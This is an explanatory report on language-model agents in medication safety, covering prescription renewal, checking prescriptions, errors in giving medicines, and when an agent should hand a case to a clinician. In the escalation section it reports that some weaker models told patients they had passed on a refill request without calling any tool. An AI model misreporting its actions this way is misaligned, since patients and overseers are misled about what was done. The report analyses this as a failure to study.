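### What a requirement would have to prevent

Jaiswal and colleagues raised a broader objection in "When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription", published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, they write that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" and note that public materials don't show that Doctronic's system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes.

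The pilot's design relies on the agent to handle simple cases and refer complicated ones, but the agent can recognize a complicated case only if the complication appears in its data. If it has only the fill record, the man on sertraline and the woman whose cardiologist stopped her lisinopril both look like simple cases. Stricter referral rules wouldn't help either of them unless the agent referred nearly everyone. A reviewing physician who sees only what the agent gathered would miss the same complications, although the physician can ask for more information, as some did in the pilot.

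The objection is strong, but it doesn't settle whether access to the health record should be compulsory, because patients who are turned away may go without their medicine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people asking for a renewal decline both the record retrieval and the telehealth appointment, and that the record would have changed the decision for two of them. A requirement prevents two unsuitable renewals and turns away 98 people who should have had their medicine. If going without is as harmful, on average, as an unsuitable renewal, the requirement does more good than harm only if fewer than two of the 98 fail to get their medicine some other way. If the record would have changed the decision for ten of the 100, the requirement would do more good than harm as long as fewer than ten of the other 90 went without.

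So the dispute depends on how often the health record would change the decision and how many of the people turned away would go without their medication. Encouraging patients to share their records would give the office a list of reasons why some decline, which is useful for improving access but doesn't help much in estimating either number. Doctronic could estimate how often the health record changes the decision by making each decision twice for patients who share theirs, once from the fill record and interview alone and once with the health record added. The estimate would be rough, since people who share their records may differ from people who don't.

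## Misjudging the individual patient when checking prescriptions

An agent can misjudge a patient even when it has the right record open and its pharmacology is correct. When an agent renews a stopped drug, by contrast, it is usually missing the fact that would have prevented the mistake.

The safety of taking lisinopril with spironolactone depends on the patient's potassium. Suppose two women take both drugs. One has heart failure, and her potassium has been a normal 4.5 mmol/L all year. The other's latest result is 6.0, which is dangerously high. If an agent that checks prescriptions advises the first woman's physician to stop the spironolactone, it raises a false alarm and may deprive her of a drug that can prolong her life. If it approves the second woman's prescription without comment, it makes an error of omission.

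Researchers measure omissions by sensitivity, the share of real problems that a checker finds, and false alarms by specificity, the share of sound prescriptions that it does not flag. A checker that flags everything has perfect sensitivity and no specificity, so the two figures have to be read together. Neither figure counts the common mistake of finding a real problem but proposing the wrong remedy.

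### A test on real NHS records

The most detailed evidence comes from Normand and colleagues, who had access to coded records for 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. The records included diagnoses, prescriptions and test results but not clinicians' notes. The main model they tested was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They gave it each patient's record in date order and told it to find medication problems that needed action and say what to do. It could not consult a drug reference or ask questions.

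From a test set of 200,000 patients, the researchers chose 300 for review:

- 100 whose records matched a known dangerous pattern, such as methotrexate without folic acid
- 100 who matched no such pattern but were similar in age, sex, number of medicines and contact with their general practice
- 100 others who matched no pattern, half of whom the model had flagged

They dropped 23 because of poor data, leaving 277. An experienced clinician then judged every problem the model had raised and the action it proposed, and looked for problems it had missed.

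The model flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found a problem that needed action, which gives a sensitivity of 100%. It also flagged 12 of the 71 patients who needed no action, which gives a specificity of 83%.

The model did much worse on the details. It got all the problems right in 121 of the 206 patients who had any, and proposed a fully correct action for only 71 of those 121. Counting the 59 patients it rightly left alone, its answer was fully correct for 130 of 277 patients, or 47%. Its sensitivity was 100% only because the researchers counted patients rather than problems. In 28 patients, everything it raised was right, but it missed something else that the clinician found.

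The clinician saw the model's answers while reviewing each patient, which probably raised the model's scores. The clinician agreed with the model on whether a patient needed action in 95.7% of cases. From repeat runs on the same records, the researchers estimated that two runs of the model would agree with each other in only 87.8% of cases. An independent reviewer would be unlikely to agree with the model more often than that. Because only one clinician reviewed the cases, the study also can't show how often two clinicians would have disagreed.

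### Contextual and factual errors

The researchers counted 178 failures in 148 patients. Only 25 were factual, meaning the model had a drug or guideline wrong. The other 153 were contextual, meaning the model applied medical knowledge badly to the patient or the setting.

| Failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when information was missing | 51 | Advised withholding a patient's methotrexate because of an interaction, without consulting the specialist who prescribed it |
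| No adjustment to the patient | 49 | Advised a new blood pressure drug for an 82-year-old whose frailty and risk of falls might outweigh the benefit |
| Misunderstanding of how care is delivered | 30 | Advised starting insulin urgently for a woman with type 1 diabetes, who must already have been getting it from a hospital |
| Unsafe order of steps | 23 | Advised stopping a contraceptive pill first and discussing a replacement afterwards |
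| Factual error | 25 | Took Zapain, which contains codeine and paracetamol, to contain tramadol |

One patient was an 80-year-old woman with coronary heart disease, heart failure, kidney disease and marked frailty. Nine months earlier she had stopped taking aspirin, a statin, a beta blocker and an ACE inhibitor. The model treated each missing drug as a gap in her care and recommended restarting all four. That might have been right for a younger, stronger patient, but the clinician judged that stopping the drugs was appropriate for someone near the end of her life.

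Adding the right rule to an agent's instructions does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. The model's instructions listed preventive medicines for very frail patients among the matters that need no action, and explained that two prescriptions for the same drug are often deliberate. The model still advised a 56-year-old woman on ramipril 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg to stop the smaller tablet as a duplicate. Her intended dose was 3.75 mg, which no single tablet contains.

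Normand and colleagues conclude that more medical knowledge would not fix most of these failures, since contextual errors outnumbered factual ones by six to one. The ratio depends partly on how they classed the cases. For example, the model advised a lower dose of apixaban for a 68-year-old man because of one kidney result, although the guidelines also require the patient to be over 80 or to weigh less than 60 kg. They classed this as treating an individual patient too rigidly, but it could equally be a factual error about the guideline. The model also suggested a 6 mg perindopril tablet, which does not exist, and they classed that as a misunderstanding of how care works. Reclassifying a few such cases as factual errors would lower the ratio, but contextual errors would still be the large majority.

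The test's design may also have caused some of the overconfidence. The instructions required a specific action and ruled out vague advice, including referrals that didn't say what needed to happen. In 42 of the 51 overconfident cases, the model acted before gathering information, but it had no way to gather any. An agent that could look up a hospital letter or question the patient might avoid some of these failures, though it would still have to recognise that something was missing.

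A clinician judged that most of the mistakes would have done little harm if someone had followed the advice without checking it, expecting no harm in 48.3% of cases, mild harm in 43.5% and moderate harm in 7.5%. One mistake could have caused severe harm. The model recommended that a 76-year-old woman with heart failure stop taking verapamil immediately. Verapamil is unsuitable in heart failure, but she was taking it to control an irregular heartbeat, so a careful prescriber would first have discussed a safer alternative with a specialist. These ratings apply when nobody reviews the advice, as when an agent can change a prescription itself.

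Fixed rules also misjudge patients. The researchers had chosen the first group using rules that flag dangerous prescribing patterns, and the clinician disagreed with 30% of those warnings. But the rules reliably found the patterns they were written to find, whereas the model identified the problem in only 43 of the 52 patients whose dangerous pattern the clinician confirmed. A checker that combined the rules with the model would catch the other nine, and the model might help to dismiss some of the rules' needless warnings.

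### Exam-style tests against pharmacists

This test did not compare the model with pharmacists. The claim that language models match pharmacists comes largely from exams. *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) describes one, RxBench, built from textbooks for training clinical pharmacists. It covers 14 types of prescription error, including wrong doses, interactions and missing allergy tests. The researchers tested 18 models, then gave 100 of the questions to 27 pharmacists from three hospitals as a two-hour, closed-book exam.

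| Type of question | Number | Best model | Principal pharmacists | Ordinary pharmacists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct option | 51 | 94% (Grok 4) | 90% | 83% |
| Several correct options | 10 | 80% (Qwen3-235B) | 23% | 22% |
| Short answer, scored from 0 to 1 | 39 | 0.43 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The leading models of mid-2025 matched or beat the pharmacists on every type of question. The gap was widest on questions with several correct options, but there were only ten of these. The short-answer questions are closer to the job, because a pharmacist reading a prescription has no list of possible mistakes to choose from. Models and pharmacists both scored much lower without such a list.

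Textbook cases also include the facts that matter and leave out most of those that don't, so a large part of judging an individual patient is done before the exam starts. Yang and colleagues accept that their cases may miss the variety of real practice. They also suggest that the pharmacists did worse partly because each specialises in one area of medicine, while the exam covered many.

Models score much lower on other exam-style tests. In April 2026, Huang and colleagues asked five models to list everything wrong with each of 100 prescriptions from a pharmacists' competition. Experts had identified 270 problems. Kimi K2 found 70% of them, DeepSeek 65%, Qwen3.5-Plus 57%, Doubao 52% and ChatGPT 45%. The ChatGPT version was GPT-4o mini, a small and old model, so its last place is little evidence of how OpenAI's stronger models would do.

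Even Kimi missed 80 problems. On average, the models found 78% of unsuitable dosage forms or routes but only 41% of medicines that did not fit the diagnosis. The researchers noted false alarms but left them out of the score, so a model could raise its score by listing every possible objection.

*RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2025) tests whether a model notices a risk that comes up in conversation. It contains 2,443 consultations, written by language models, in which the patient has a condition or takes a medicine that makes some treatments unsafe. The model chooses between an irrelevant drug, one that treats the complaint but is unsafe for this patient, and one that is both effective and safe. The best of eight models, DeepSeek-R1, chose correctly in 59% of the cases involving an unsuitable condition and 38% of those involving an interaction. GPT-4 was correct in 43% and 30%.

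Random guessing would score about 33%, so seven of the eight models did worse than chance on interactions. Models would be likely to score this low if they matched the drug to the complaint and ignored the patient's other medicines. A flawed answer key could also explain the low scores. Zhao and colleagues counted a drug as safe if their database listed no matching risk for it, so a gap in the database could make a dangerous drug the "correct" answer. GPT-4 scored the quality of the cases, and the models are now old. The test is better evidence of a type of mistake than of how often current models make it.

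### Pharmacists with and without a model

Hospitals mostly propose to have pharmacists work with a model, which exams comparing the two don't test. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested this arrangement with six pharmacists from two hospitals. The researchers wrote 40 fictional cases across 16 medical and surgical specialties and planted 91 errors in them, adapted from a hospital's own error reports. The cases were complex, with a median of 13 medication orders each. Each pharmacist reviewed one set of cases alone and a different set with advice from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the five models the team had tried. To get credit for an error, a pharmacist had to identify the medicine and the problem and propose a suitable, safe action.

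Pharmacists got 61% of the errors right with the model and 46% without it. The model alone got about half right. The difference between the three conditions was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), and in so small a trial it could easily be due to chance.

The model seemed to help most with the 29 errors that could have caused serious harm. Pharmacists who used it caught 66% of these, which the researchers describe as 1.5 times the figure for pharmacists alone, and the model alone caught 52%. Pharmacists also filtered out some of the model's false alarms. Only about a third of the problems the model flagged by itself were real, compared with 57% of those pharmacists flagged with its help.

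When the error was an unsuitable dose, frequency or duration, however, pharmacists did worse with the model, getting 43% right compared with 52% alone. Ong and colleagues suggest that the model's general training did not match local dosing practice. Giving it the hospital's guidelines and drug monographs did not help, and its overall accuracy went from 51% to 49%. Poor advice can evidently make pharmacists less accurate, although the study is too small to show how often.

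Looking things up helped far more in a simpler task. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* covers 213 real prescriptions from a Shanghai hospital in late 2025. Experts judged 62 of them inappropriate. For each prescription, the software gave a small open model, Qwen3-14B, the matching text from the manufacturers' package inserts. This cut the share of prescriptions on which the model made a false statement from 19.7% to 4.7%. Two junior pharmacists found 34 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions unaided and 61 with the model. With the model, they also raised slightly fewer false alarms and took about half as long.

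Alone, the model flagged all 62 flawed prescriptions, along with 15 of the 151 sound ones. Its detection rate on these real prescriptions was higher than that of the unaided pharmacists. But in 51 of the 62, the problem was that the medicine did not suit the recorded diagnosis, which a reader can often check by comparing the diagnosis with the insert. The typical prescription had two drugs, and none of the 213 contained a significant interaction or a confirmed contraindication. The model was therefore not tested on the kind of mistake that the NHS study found so often. In that study, scores fell from 0.83 out of 1 for patients on up to four medicines to 0.65 for those on 15 or more.

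### Newer models and longer lists

*RxEval* tests more recent models on 1,547 harder questions about real patients. Each question gives part of a hospital record, up to the moment when a clinician wrote a prescription, and the model must choose the right medicines, doses and routes from a list. A language model wrote the wrong options by altering one step in the reasoning behind the real prescription, so each would suit a slightly different patient. For someone with pneumonia and a penicillin allergy, a wrong option might be the standard antibiotic for people without the allergy. A physician checked 95 of the wrong options and found none appropriate, though 3% were debatable.

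GPT-5 chose exactly the right set of medicines in 48.7% of questions, GPT-5.4 in 47.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 46.1%. All eight commercial models tested score above 89% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, so a model can do well on exams and still choose poorly for a particular patient.

Exact match is a strict standard, since leaving out one drug of seven counts as a complete failure. GPT-5 was right 69% of the time when the correct answer was one medicine, but only 6% when it was seven or more. The answer key is also what the clinicians prescribed, which may not have been the only good choice, and no clinicians took the test for comparison.

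Of the two strongest models, GPT-5.4 found 70% of the right medicines and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 85%. GPT-5.4's choices were correct slightly more often, at 79% compared with 77% for Gemini. A team that wants few omissions might prefer Gemini, but a slightly larger share of its suggestions would be unsuitable.

GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin for a patient with a recorded allergy to heparin, a closely related drug. When the researchers repeated the allergy list at the end of the prompt, the models corrected 85.4% of their allergy mistakes. Software can therefore prevent some of these oversights by repeating critical facts at the end of the prompt.

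Models have also improved between generations. On a combined measure of wrong and missing choices, GPT-4o scored 58.9 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 71.8. Gemini rose from 70.2 to 77.1 between versions 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. But GPT-5.4 scored 71.9, almost the same as GPT-5. None of these tests includes the stronger models that developers have released since.

In open-ended advice, omissions are the larger danger. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) turned real questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists into 100 cases. A panel of 29 physicians rated the benefit or harm of 4,249 possible actions, including tests, medicines, counselling and follow-up. In the latest version, with tests from mid-2026, following a system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing.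 More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

These figures cover all medical advice, so they are not error rates for checking prescriptions. The scoring was also strict, and an action often counted as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician might arrange without prompting. Still, omissions are hard for a reader to catch, because nothing in the answer may show that something is missing.

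Models also did worse when irrelevant details changed. Wu and colleagues altered details of the cases, such as the patient's past illnesses, in ways that specialists had confirmed should not affect the advice, and every model's performance fell. Training can create a related problem. *MedGuardBench* (2026) trained models to spot hazards in 5,001 prescriptions written for invented patients. On real patients, the trained models identified hazards well but raised false alarms. The paper attributes the false alarms partly to its simple invented profiles, which taught the models to treat any detail about a patient as a sign of risk.

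### What the comparisons with pharmacists leave out

Language models have matched or beaten pharmacists on textbook questions and on short outpatient prescriptions, but these results don't show how the two compare on a patient with 15 medicines and three specialists. The model in the NHS study was fully right less than half the time, and the study did not test whether a pharmacist working from the same coded records would have done better.

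The tests also leave out much of what pharmacists do when they are unsure. A pharmacist at work can consult a reference, call the prescriber or ask the patient why she takes two strengths of ramipril. A closed-book exam allows none of this and gives no marks for recognising when to ask. Acting without enough information was the largest category of failure in the NHS study, so the exams probably overstate the models' ability.

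Finally, most tests contain a far higher share of errors than a pharmacy sees, which makes false alarms look less troublesome than they are. In the Shanghai sample, 29% of prescriptions had a problem, so 62 of the model's 77 alerts were right. If only 3% of prescriptions at another pharmacy had a problem and the model performed equally well, it would catch all 30 problem prescriptions in every 1,000. It would also flag about 96 of the 970 sound ones, so about three in four alerts would be false.

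Pharmacists and physicians soon learn to ignore a system like that. Ong and colleagues cite research in which physicians overrode as many as 95% of the alerts from rule-based software. If an agent with the same error rates could refuse prescriptions itself, it would turn away 96 patients with sound prescriptions to stop 30 unsound ones.

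## Errors when medicines are given or taken

A physician can reject an agent's bad advice, and a pharmacist can question a prescription that looks wrong. By the time someone gives or takes the medicine, there is often no one left to check it. On a ward, the nurse is usually the last person who could notice a mistake. At home, it is the patient or a relative, who may not know how to recognize one.

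Eze, Marufu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, define a medication administration error as a deviation from the prescriber's order, the manufacturer's instructions or the hospital's policy. Suppose a physician orders 1 g of the antibiotic vancomycin every 12 hours, as a drip lasting at least an hour. The nurse could make any of these errors:

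- wrong patient: she gives it to the man in the next bed
- wrong drug: she hangs a different antibiotic
- wrong dose: she gives 2 g
- wrong route: she injects it into a muscle
- wrong time: she starts the drip four hours late
- wrong rate: she runs it in over ten minutes, and the patient's blood pressure drops
- omitted or doubled dose: nobody gives it, or two nurses both do

### Error rates on wards and at home

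These errors are far more common than pharmacy dispensing errors. *Medication Administration Errors* (MacDowell, Cabri and Davis, 2021) cites a review of 91 studies that observed staff giving medicines in hospitals and long-term care. The median error rate was between 8% and 25%, but about 50% for intravenous drugs when doses given at the wrong time were included. *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* (2026) puts the rate for hospitalised children at 32% of doses.

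Reported error rates depend heavily on how researchers calculate them. *Prevalence of medication administration errors in hospitalized adults* (2023) found that studies fell into two groups, with pooled rates of 15% and 26%, that differed mainly in the denominator they used. Most errors do little harm. Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) report in *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* that English hospitals make an estimated 37 million errors a year, of which 7.5% cause moderate or severe harm.

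Nurses seldom give the wrong drug. In *Clinical and economic impact of medication administration errors among neonates*, observers watched 1,093 doses given to newborns and counted 1,288 errors. Only one was a wrong drug, while 272 were drugs given at the wrong rate, 231 were mistakes in preparing the drug and 219 were wrong doses.

Carers make errors with 1.9% to 33% of the medicines they give at home, according to *Carers' Medication Administration Errors in the Domiciliary Setting* (Parand, Garfield and colleagues, 2016). Nearly all of the 36 studies it reviewed concerned parents and children. Carers probably overlook many of their own mistakes. The 685 Spanish carers surveyed in *Enhancing safe medication use in home care* reported an average of 13.5 errors a year each, but someone who gives five medicines a day would make about 35 a year even at the 1.9% rate.

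### Barcode scanning and pump limits

Many hospitals use bedside software to catch these errors. With barcode scanning, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine's package, and the software warns her if either doesn't match the order. MacDowell and colleagues cite a study of scanning in which errors other than wrong-time errors fell by 41%. But scanning can't detect how much of a vial the nurse draws up or how fast she injects it, which were the common errors with newborns. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, four systematic reviews suggest that scanning also has little effect on wrong-time errors.

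Nurses often work around the scanner, for example when a wristband is unreadable or a package has no barcode. In a Dutch study of 5,793 doses, included in Eze and colleagues' review, nurses used at least one workaround for 62.7% of doses. Doses with workarounds had about three times the risk of an error, though some of the difference may be because nurses use workarounds when a dose is already difficult.

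Most US hospitals use smart infusion pumps for drips. The nurse selects the drug from a library in the pump, which holds the hospital's dose limits, and the pump warns her or refuses to start if she enters a dose outside them. This protects the patient only if the nurse uses the library, and one study found that use varied from 62% to 98%.

Some hospitals connect infusion pumps to the health record, so that the order fills in the settings and the nurse doesn't have to type them. In *Evaluating the Impact of Smart Infusion Pump Interoperability*, Borrelli, Lucaci and colleagues (2025) found three studies that compared errors before and after hospitals made this connection. In one, from an Australian intensive care unit, the share of infusions with an unintended discrepancy fell from 20.9% to 2.0%. None of the three measured harm to patients. The reviewers work for Becton Dickinson, which makes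 infusion pumps.

### How an assistant could defeat these checks

A hospital could give nurses a language model assistant that summarises the medication chart, answers questions or schedules doses. An error in each of these tasks could get past the scanner or the pump in a different way.

A summary written by an assistant could tempt nurses to leave the chart behind, as some already do without one. *“I know I shouldn't but …” the inevitable tension of using workarounds* describes nurses who left the computer cart in the corridor, memorised the doses, or gave medicines from a printout and signed for them before or afterwards. A summary on a phone would be more convenient than a printout. If it left out a drug, scanning would not catch the omission because the nurse would never pick up the package. If a physician stopped a drug after the assistant wrote the summary, a scan would catch the change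 only if the nurse scanned before giving the dose.

An assistant's wrong answer can cause an error that barcode scanning doesn't catch. Suppose a nurse asks whether she can crush metoprolol for a patient with a feeding tube. Ordinary metoprolol tablets can be crushed, but crushing the extended-release version releases a whole day's dose at once. If she has the extended-release version and the assistant says yes without asking which version it is, the scan won't catch the error because the package matches the order. Staff also make this kind of mistake without an assistant. *Impact of clinical pharmacist interventions on medication administration via enteral feeding tubes* describes a neurology ward where observers counted 47 unsuitable uses of feeding tubes among 34 patients, and for 24 of them the hospital had no suitable alternative form. An assistant that could see the exact product might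 prevent some of these.

A second nurse often checks high-risk drugs such as insulin. MacDowell and colleagues cite research suggesting that such a check can catch 93% of errors, but only if the second nurse works independently. If both nurses ask the same assistant and it gives one of them a wrong answer, it is likely to give the other the same answer.

An agent that schedules doses can change the times that the barcode scanner checks against. If a patient on vancomycin misses the 8 am dose because of an imaging scan, the agent might move it to 2 pm and leave the next one at 8 pm. The patient then gets two doses six hours apart instead of 12, and the software treats both as on time.

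An infusion pump can also miss an error in the patient's weight. A common starting rate for the blood thinner heparin is 18 units per kilogram per hour, or 1,260 units an hour for a patient who weighs 70 kg. If an assistant records the patient's weight in pounds, 154, as kilograms, the rate becomes 2,772 units an hour. A pump that checks only the dose per kilogram would not detect the error, because that dose is still 18 units. Connecting the pump to the health record would prevent a typing mistake, but the pump would still receive the wrong weight if the assistant had put it in the record.

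### Tests of language models on nursing tasks

There is little direct evidence, and most of it comes from written questions. In *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025) gave nine dose calculations to 101 children's nurses and three language models. One question was how many millilitres of the painkiller dipyrone to give a 10 kg child at 10 mg per kilogram, from a bottle with 1.25 g in 5 ml. The child needs 100 mg and each millilitre contains 250 mg, so the answer is 0.4 ml.

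The nurses averaged 93%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic got every question right, while Llama 3 8B, a small open model, got three of the nine wrong, calculating too low a dose each time. These models date from 2024, and today's leading models should have no trouble with the arithmetic. But the questions supplied the correct weight and concentration. On a ward, an agent might take the weight from an old record and get the wrong dose even if its arithmetic is correct.

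*Evaluation of large language models for nursing support* tested five models on questions about blood clots in pregnancy and after birth. Three performed strongly, but Huatuo and Kimi were less reliable on treatment. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models in Clinical Nursing*, write that the effectiveness of language models in nursing practice is uncertain. Answers to written questions can't show whether a nurse using an assistant scans less often or notices the assistant's mistakes.

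### Counselling patients at home

Patients can skip a dose, crush a tablet or stop a drug on an agent's advice without anyone's approval. If an agent persuades a patient to stop taking metoprolol because she feels dizzy, her physician may find out only at the next appointment.

Chatbots do well on common questions. In Erkan, Rahman and colleagues' *ChatGPT and Gemini in warfarin counseling* (2025), four surgeons rated answers to 40 questions about the blood thinner warfarin, giving ChatGPT-4o 4.38 out of 5 for scientific adequacy and Gemini 4.17. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* reports mean accuracy of 92.7% for Copilot and 97.6% for Gemini on questions about 20 cancer drugs. But unlike the answers to most common questions, which are the same for everyone, advice about a dose often depends on facts that the patient hasn't mentioned.

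Sabel and colleagues designed their emergency contraception prototype to collect those facts. Finnish law requires extra counselling for these pills, and the team broke the pharmacist's task into 35 goals and sub-goals. They then wrote the agent a script that gives, for each step, the goal, a risk score from 1 to 5, a rule for checking that the agent has completed the step, and what comes next. Between steps the agent can talk freely, answer questions and ask for clarification.

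An earlier version of the agent followed a fixed path and was too rigid for real conversations. In the new version, the model sometimes continued with confident replies when the conversation departed from the script, and could skip a step. Models also tend to accept what a customer tells them without checking it, so the developers want the agent to ask follow-up questions. For example, if a pill contains lactose and the customer is lactose intolerant, the agent should ask how severe the intolerance is. The developers suggest printing a summary of the conversation so that a pharmacist can check the recommendation at the checkout. They describe the system as a proof of concept and have not reported a trial with customers.

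### Adjusting insulin

Insulin is the hardest of these cases because patients change the dose themselves, often several times a day, and too much can kill. The best early evidence for an automated adviser comes from a small randomised trial that Nayak and colleagues at Stanford published in 2023. For eight weeks, 32 adults with type 2 diabetes adjusted their long-acting insulin either with a voice assistant on a smart speaker or with ordinary care. About half the patients using the assistant reached the right dose within 15 days, but fewer than half of those in ordinary care had reached it by the end of the trial. The assistant, which was not a language model agent, asked for blood sugar readings and applied a dosing rule that a clinician had chosen.

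More recent successes also come from narrow systems. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial in which machine learning software set insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Over five days, their blood sugar was in the target range 76.4% of the time, compared with 73.6% for patients dosed by senior specialists.

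Language models have a weaker record. In *Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models*, five specialists rated 300 treatment recommendations from three small models trained on health records. Of these recommendations, 32 (10.7%) were considered potentially risky by at least one specialist.

Insulin still working from an earlier dose can make a new dose dangerous. Suppose a child's blood sugar is 300 mg/dL, the target is 100, and each unit of insulin lowers it by 50. Based on these numbers alone, she needs four units. But if she had four units an hour ago and three are still active, those three will lower her blood sugar to about 150, and she needs only one more. Another four would leave seven units active, enough to cause a life-threatening low. If she has just eaten, the calculation changes because she may need the earlier insulin for the meal.

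An agent has to ask about recent insulin and food before it suggests a dose. *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia* tests this with a scenario in which a parent asks what to do about a high blood sugar reading, with or without details such as when the child last had insulin or a meal.

Some developers try to avoid the problem by limiting what the system does. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to explain readings from a glucose sensor, not to decide treatment. Its explanations may still affect treatment, since a patient who learns that her blood sugar drops at 3 am may cut her evening insulin without asking anyone.

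### A forgotten anticoagulant dose

A man types to his pharmacy's agent at 3 pm: "I forgot my blood thinner. Should I take it now?" Too little of an anticoagulant (a drug that prevents clots) raises the risk of a stroke, and too much raises the risk of bleeding. The US labels and the usual advice give different answers depending on the drug and the schedule:

| Medicine | Forgotten dose | What to do at 3 pm |
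|---|---|---|
| Apixaban, 8 am and 8 pm | 8 am today | Take it now, and the next at 8 pm |
| Dabigatran, 8 am and 8 pm | 8 am today | Skip it, because the next is less than six hours away |
| Rivaroxaban 15 mg, 8 am and 8 pm, in the first three weeks after a clot | 8 am today | Take it now, to reach 30 mg for the day |
| Rivaroxaban 20 mg, once a day with dinner | Last night | Skip it, and take tonight's as usual |

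An agent that gives every patient the same rule about missed doses will be wrong for some of them. Even "never take two doses together" has an exception, since the rivaroxaban label allows a patient on 15 mg twice a day who misses a dose to take two tablets at once to make up the day's total.

Respectable sources disagree about missed doses of apixaban. The European Heart Rhythm Association advises taking a forgotten dose only within half the interval between doses, which is six hours for a drug taken twice a day. Seven hours have passed, so it would generally advise the man to skip the dose, though it allows more time for patients with a high risk of stroke and a low risk of bleeding. Taking or skipping one tablet will rarely matter much. But an agent may give the same answer to thousands of patients, some of whom forget often, so a clinician should choose the rule in advance.

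When a patient reports a missed dose, the agent can take the drug and strength from his fill record, but it has to ask when the dose was due and whether he is sure he missed it. It can then look up what to do in a fixed table instead of recalling the rule from memory. If he has missed several days, or mentions bleeding or sudden weakness, he needs to talk to a person.

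## When an agent must hand a case to a person

If a patient asks an agent about a missed dose of a blood thinner and mentions bleeding, the agent should escalate the case, meaning hand it to a pharmacist, nurse or physician. A missed escalation is a case the agent settled itself when a person should have decided it, and an over-escalation is a case the agent handed off when it could safely have settled it.

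Failing to escalate a case is an error even when no one is harmed. An agent that renews spironolactone for a patient whose last potassium test was two years ago should have asked a physician first, even if her potassium turns out to be normal. Turning a patient away without consulting anyone is also a missed escalation, because the agent has still decided the case itself.

A handover can also fail after the agent has decided to make it. The case may go to someone who can't help, or sit in a queue until the patient's tablets run out. The agent may also tell the patient that it has passed on her request without having called any tool to do so, as some weaker models did with refills in tests.

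### Trading one error for the other

Suppose an agent gives each renewal request a risk score from 0 to 100 and sends every request above a cut-off to a physician. Of 1,000 requests, 100 need a person. With invented numbers, three cut-offs might work out like this:

| Cut-off | Rightly escalated | Missed | Over-escalated | Physician's workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 65 | 35 | 40 | 105 cases |
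| 50 | 85 | 15 | 120 | 205 cases |
| 30 | 95 | 5 | 300 | 395 cases |

Lowering the cut-off from 70 to 50 catches 20 more cases but adds 80 needless referrals, or four for each extra case caught. Lowering it again, from 50 to 30, adds 18 needless referrals for each extra case, so it is worthwhile only if missing a case does at least 18 times as much harm as a needless referral.

The balance between the harm of a delay and the harm of a careless renewal depends on the drug. A delayed cholesterol tablet matters little, so a cautious agent does little damage. With apixaban, a delay risks a stroke, and a careless renewal could go to someone who is already bleeding. A single cut-off for handing cases to a person is therefore unlikely to suit every drug in a formulary of about 190.

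Needless referrals also delay the necessary ones. If a physician spends six minutes on each case, the lowest cut-off in the table creates almost 40 hours of work and the middle one about 20. Three in four referrals at the lowest cut-off are needless, so a physician may start to skim referrals, as many do with software alerts.

Changing the cut-off for referring cases to a person trades missed referrals for unnecessary ones, or the reverse. Better information can reduce both, because an agent that can see last month's normal potassium result no longer has to choose between guessing and referring.

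### Who can trigger a handover in Utah

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic lets a pharmacist, the patient or the software itself start an escalation.

Pharmacists can send any renewal the agent makes to one of Doctronic's Utah-licensed physicians, and the company must give them a direct way to do so. This is the only trigger that works after the agent has approved a renewal, so it can catch a missed escalation before the patient gets the medicine. For example, a pharmacist might notice that a patient collecting metoprolol looks faint. Pharmacists can also contact the original prescriber, whose details Doctronic can supply on request, according to the Utah office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. But pharmacists must first spot the problem, and an unsuitable renewal rarely stands out.

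Patients can ask for a physician at any point without giving a reason. This helps people who know something is wrong or distrust the software. The man with undiagnosed mania in the earlier example felt better than ever, so he had no reason to ask.

The software must refer a case by itself under any of these conditions:

- **Complexity.** The clinical complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds". A patient with kidney disease who takes nine medicines would presumably qualify.
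- **Conflicting information.** The label reads 10 mg a day, for instance, but the patient says she takes 20 mg.
- **Possible complications.** The patient's condition suggests that a medicine may be causing trouble, as when someone on lisinopril reports fainting.

Elsewhere the agreement adds cases that fall outside clinical guidelines and those where the fill record shows a newer dose or schedule.

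Ordinary code can detect some of these conflicts, such as two different doses, every time. Recognizing complexity or complications usually requires the language model to interpret what the patient has written. "I get a bit woozy in the mornings" might describe low blood pressure or a bad night's sleep, and an agent that assumes poor sleep won't apply the rule about complications.

### What the agreement leaves open

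The agreement gives no values for the complexity thresholds and doesn't define complexity, which could mean the number of medicines, the number of illnesses, a score from the language model or something else. It also doesn't specify how large a discrepancy must be to count as a conflict. For example, a patient who takes her evening tablet in the morning isn't following the label, but few physicians would want to be notified.

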